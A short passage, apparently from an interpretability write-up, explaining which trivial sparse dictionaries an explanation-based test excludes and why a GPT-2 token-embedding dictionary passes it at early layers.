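The test rules out copied activations and the infinitely wide dictionary, since neither has latents that a short explanation could predict. It does not rule out the dictionary of GPT-2's embeddings. Each latent there corresponds to one token, so an explanation such as "the token is 'the'" predicts it perfectly, and the explained loss at that point in the network would equal the untouched loss. The test becomes hard to pass only at later layers, where the activations depend on what the model has computed from the text.
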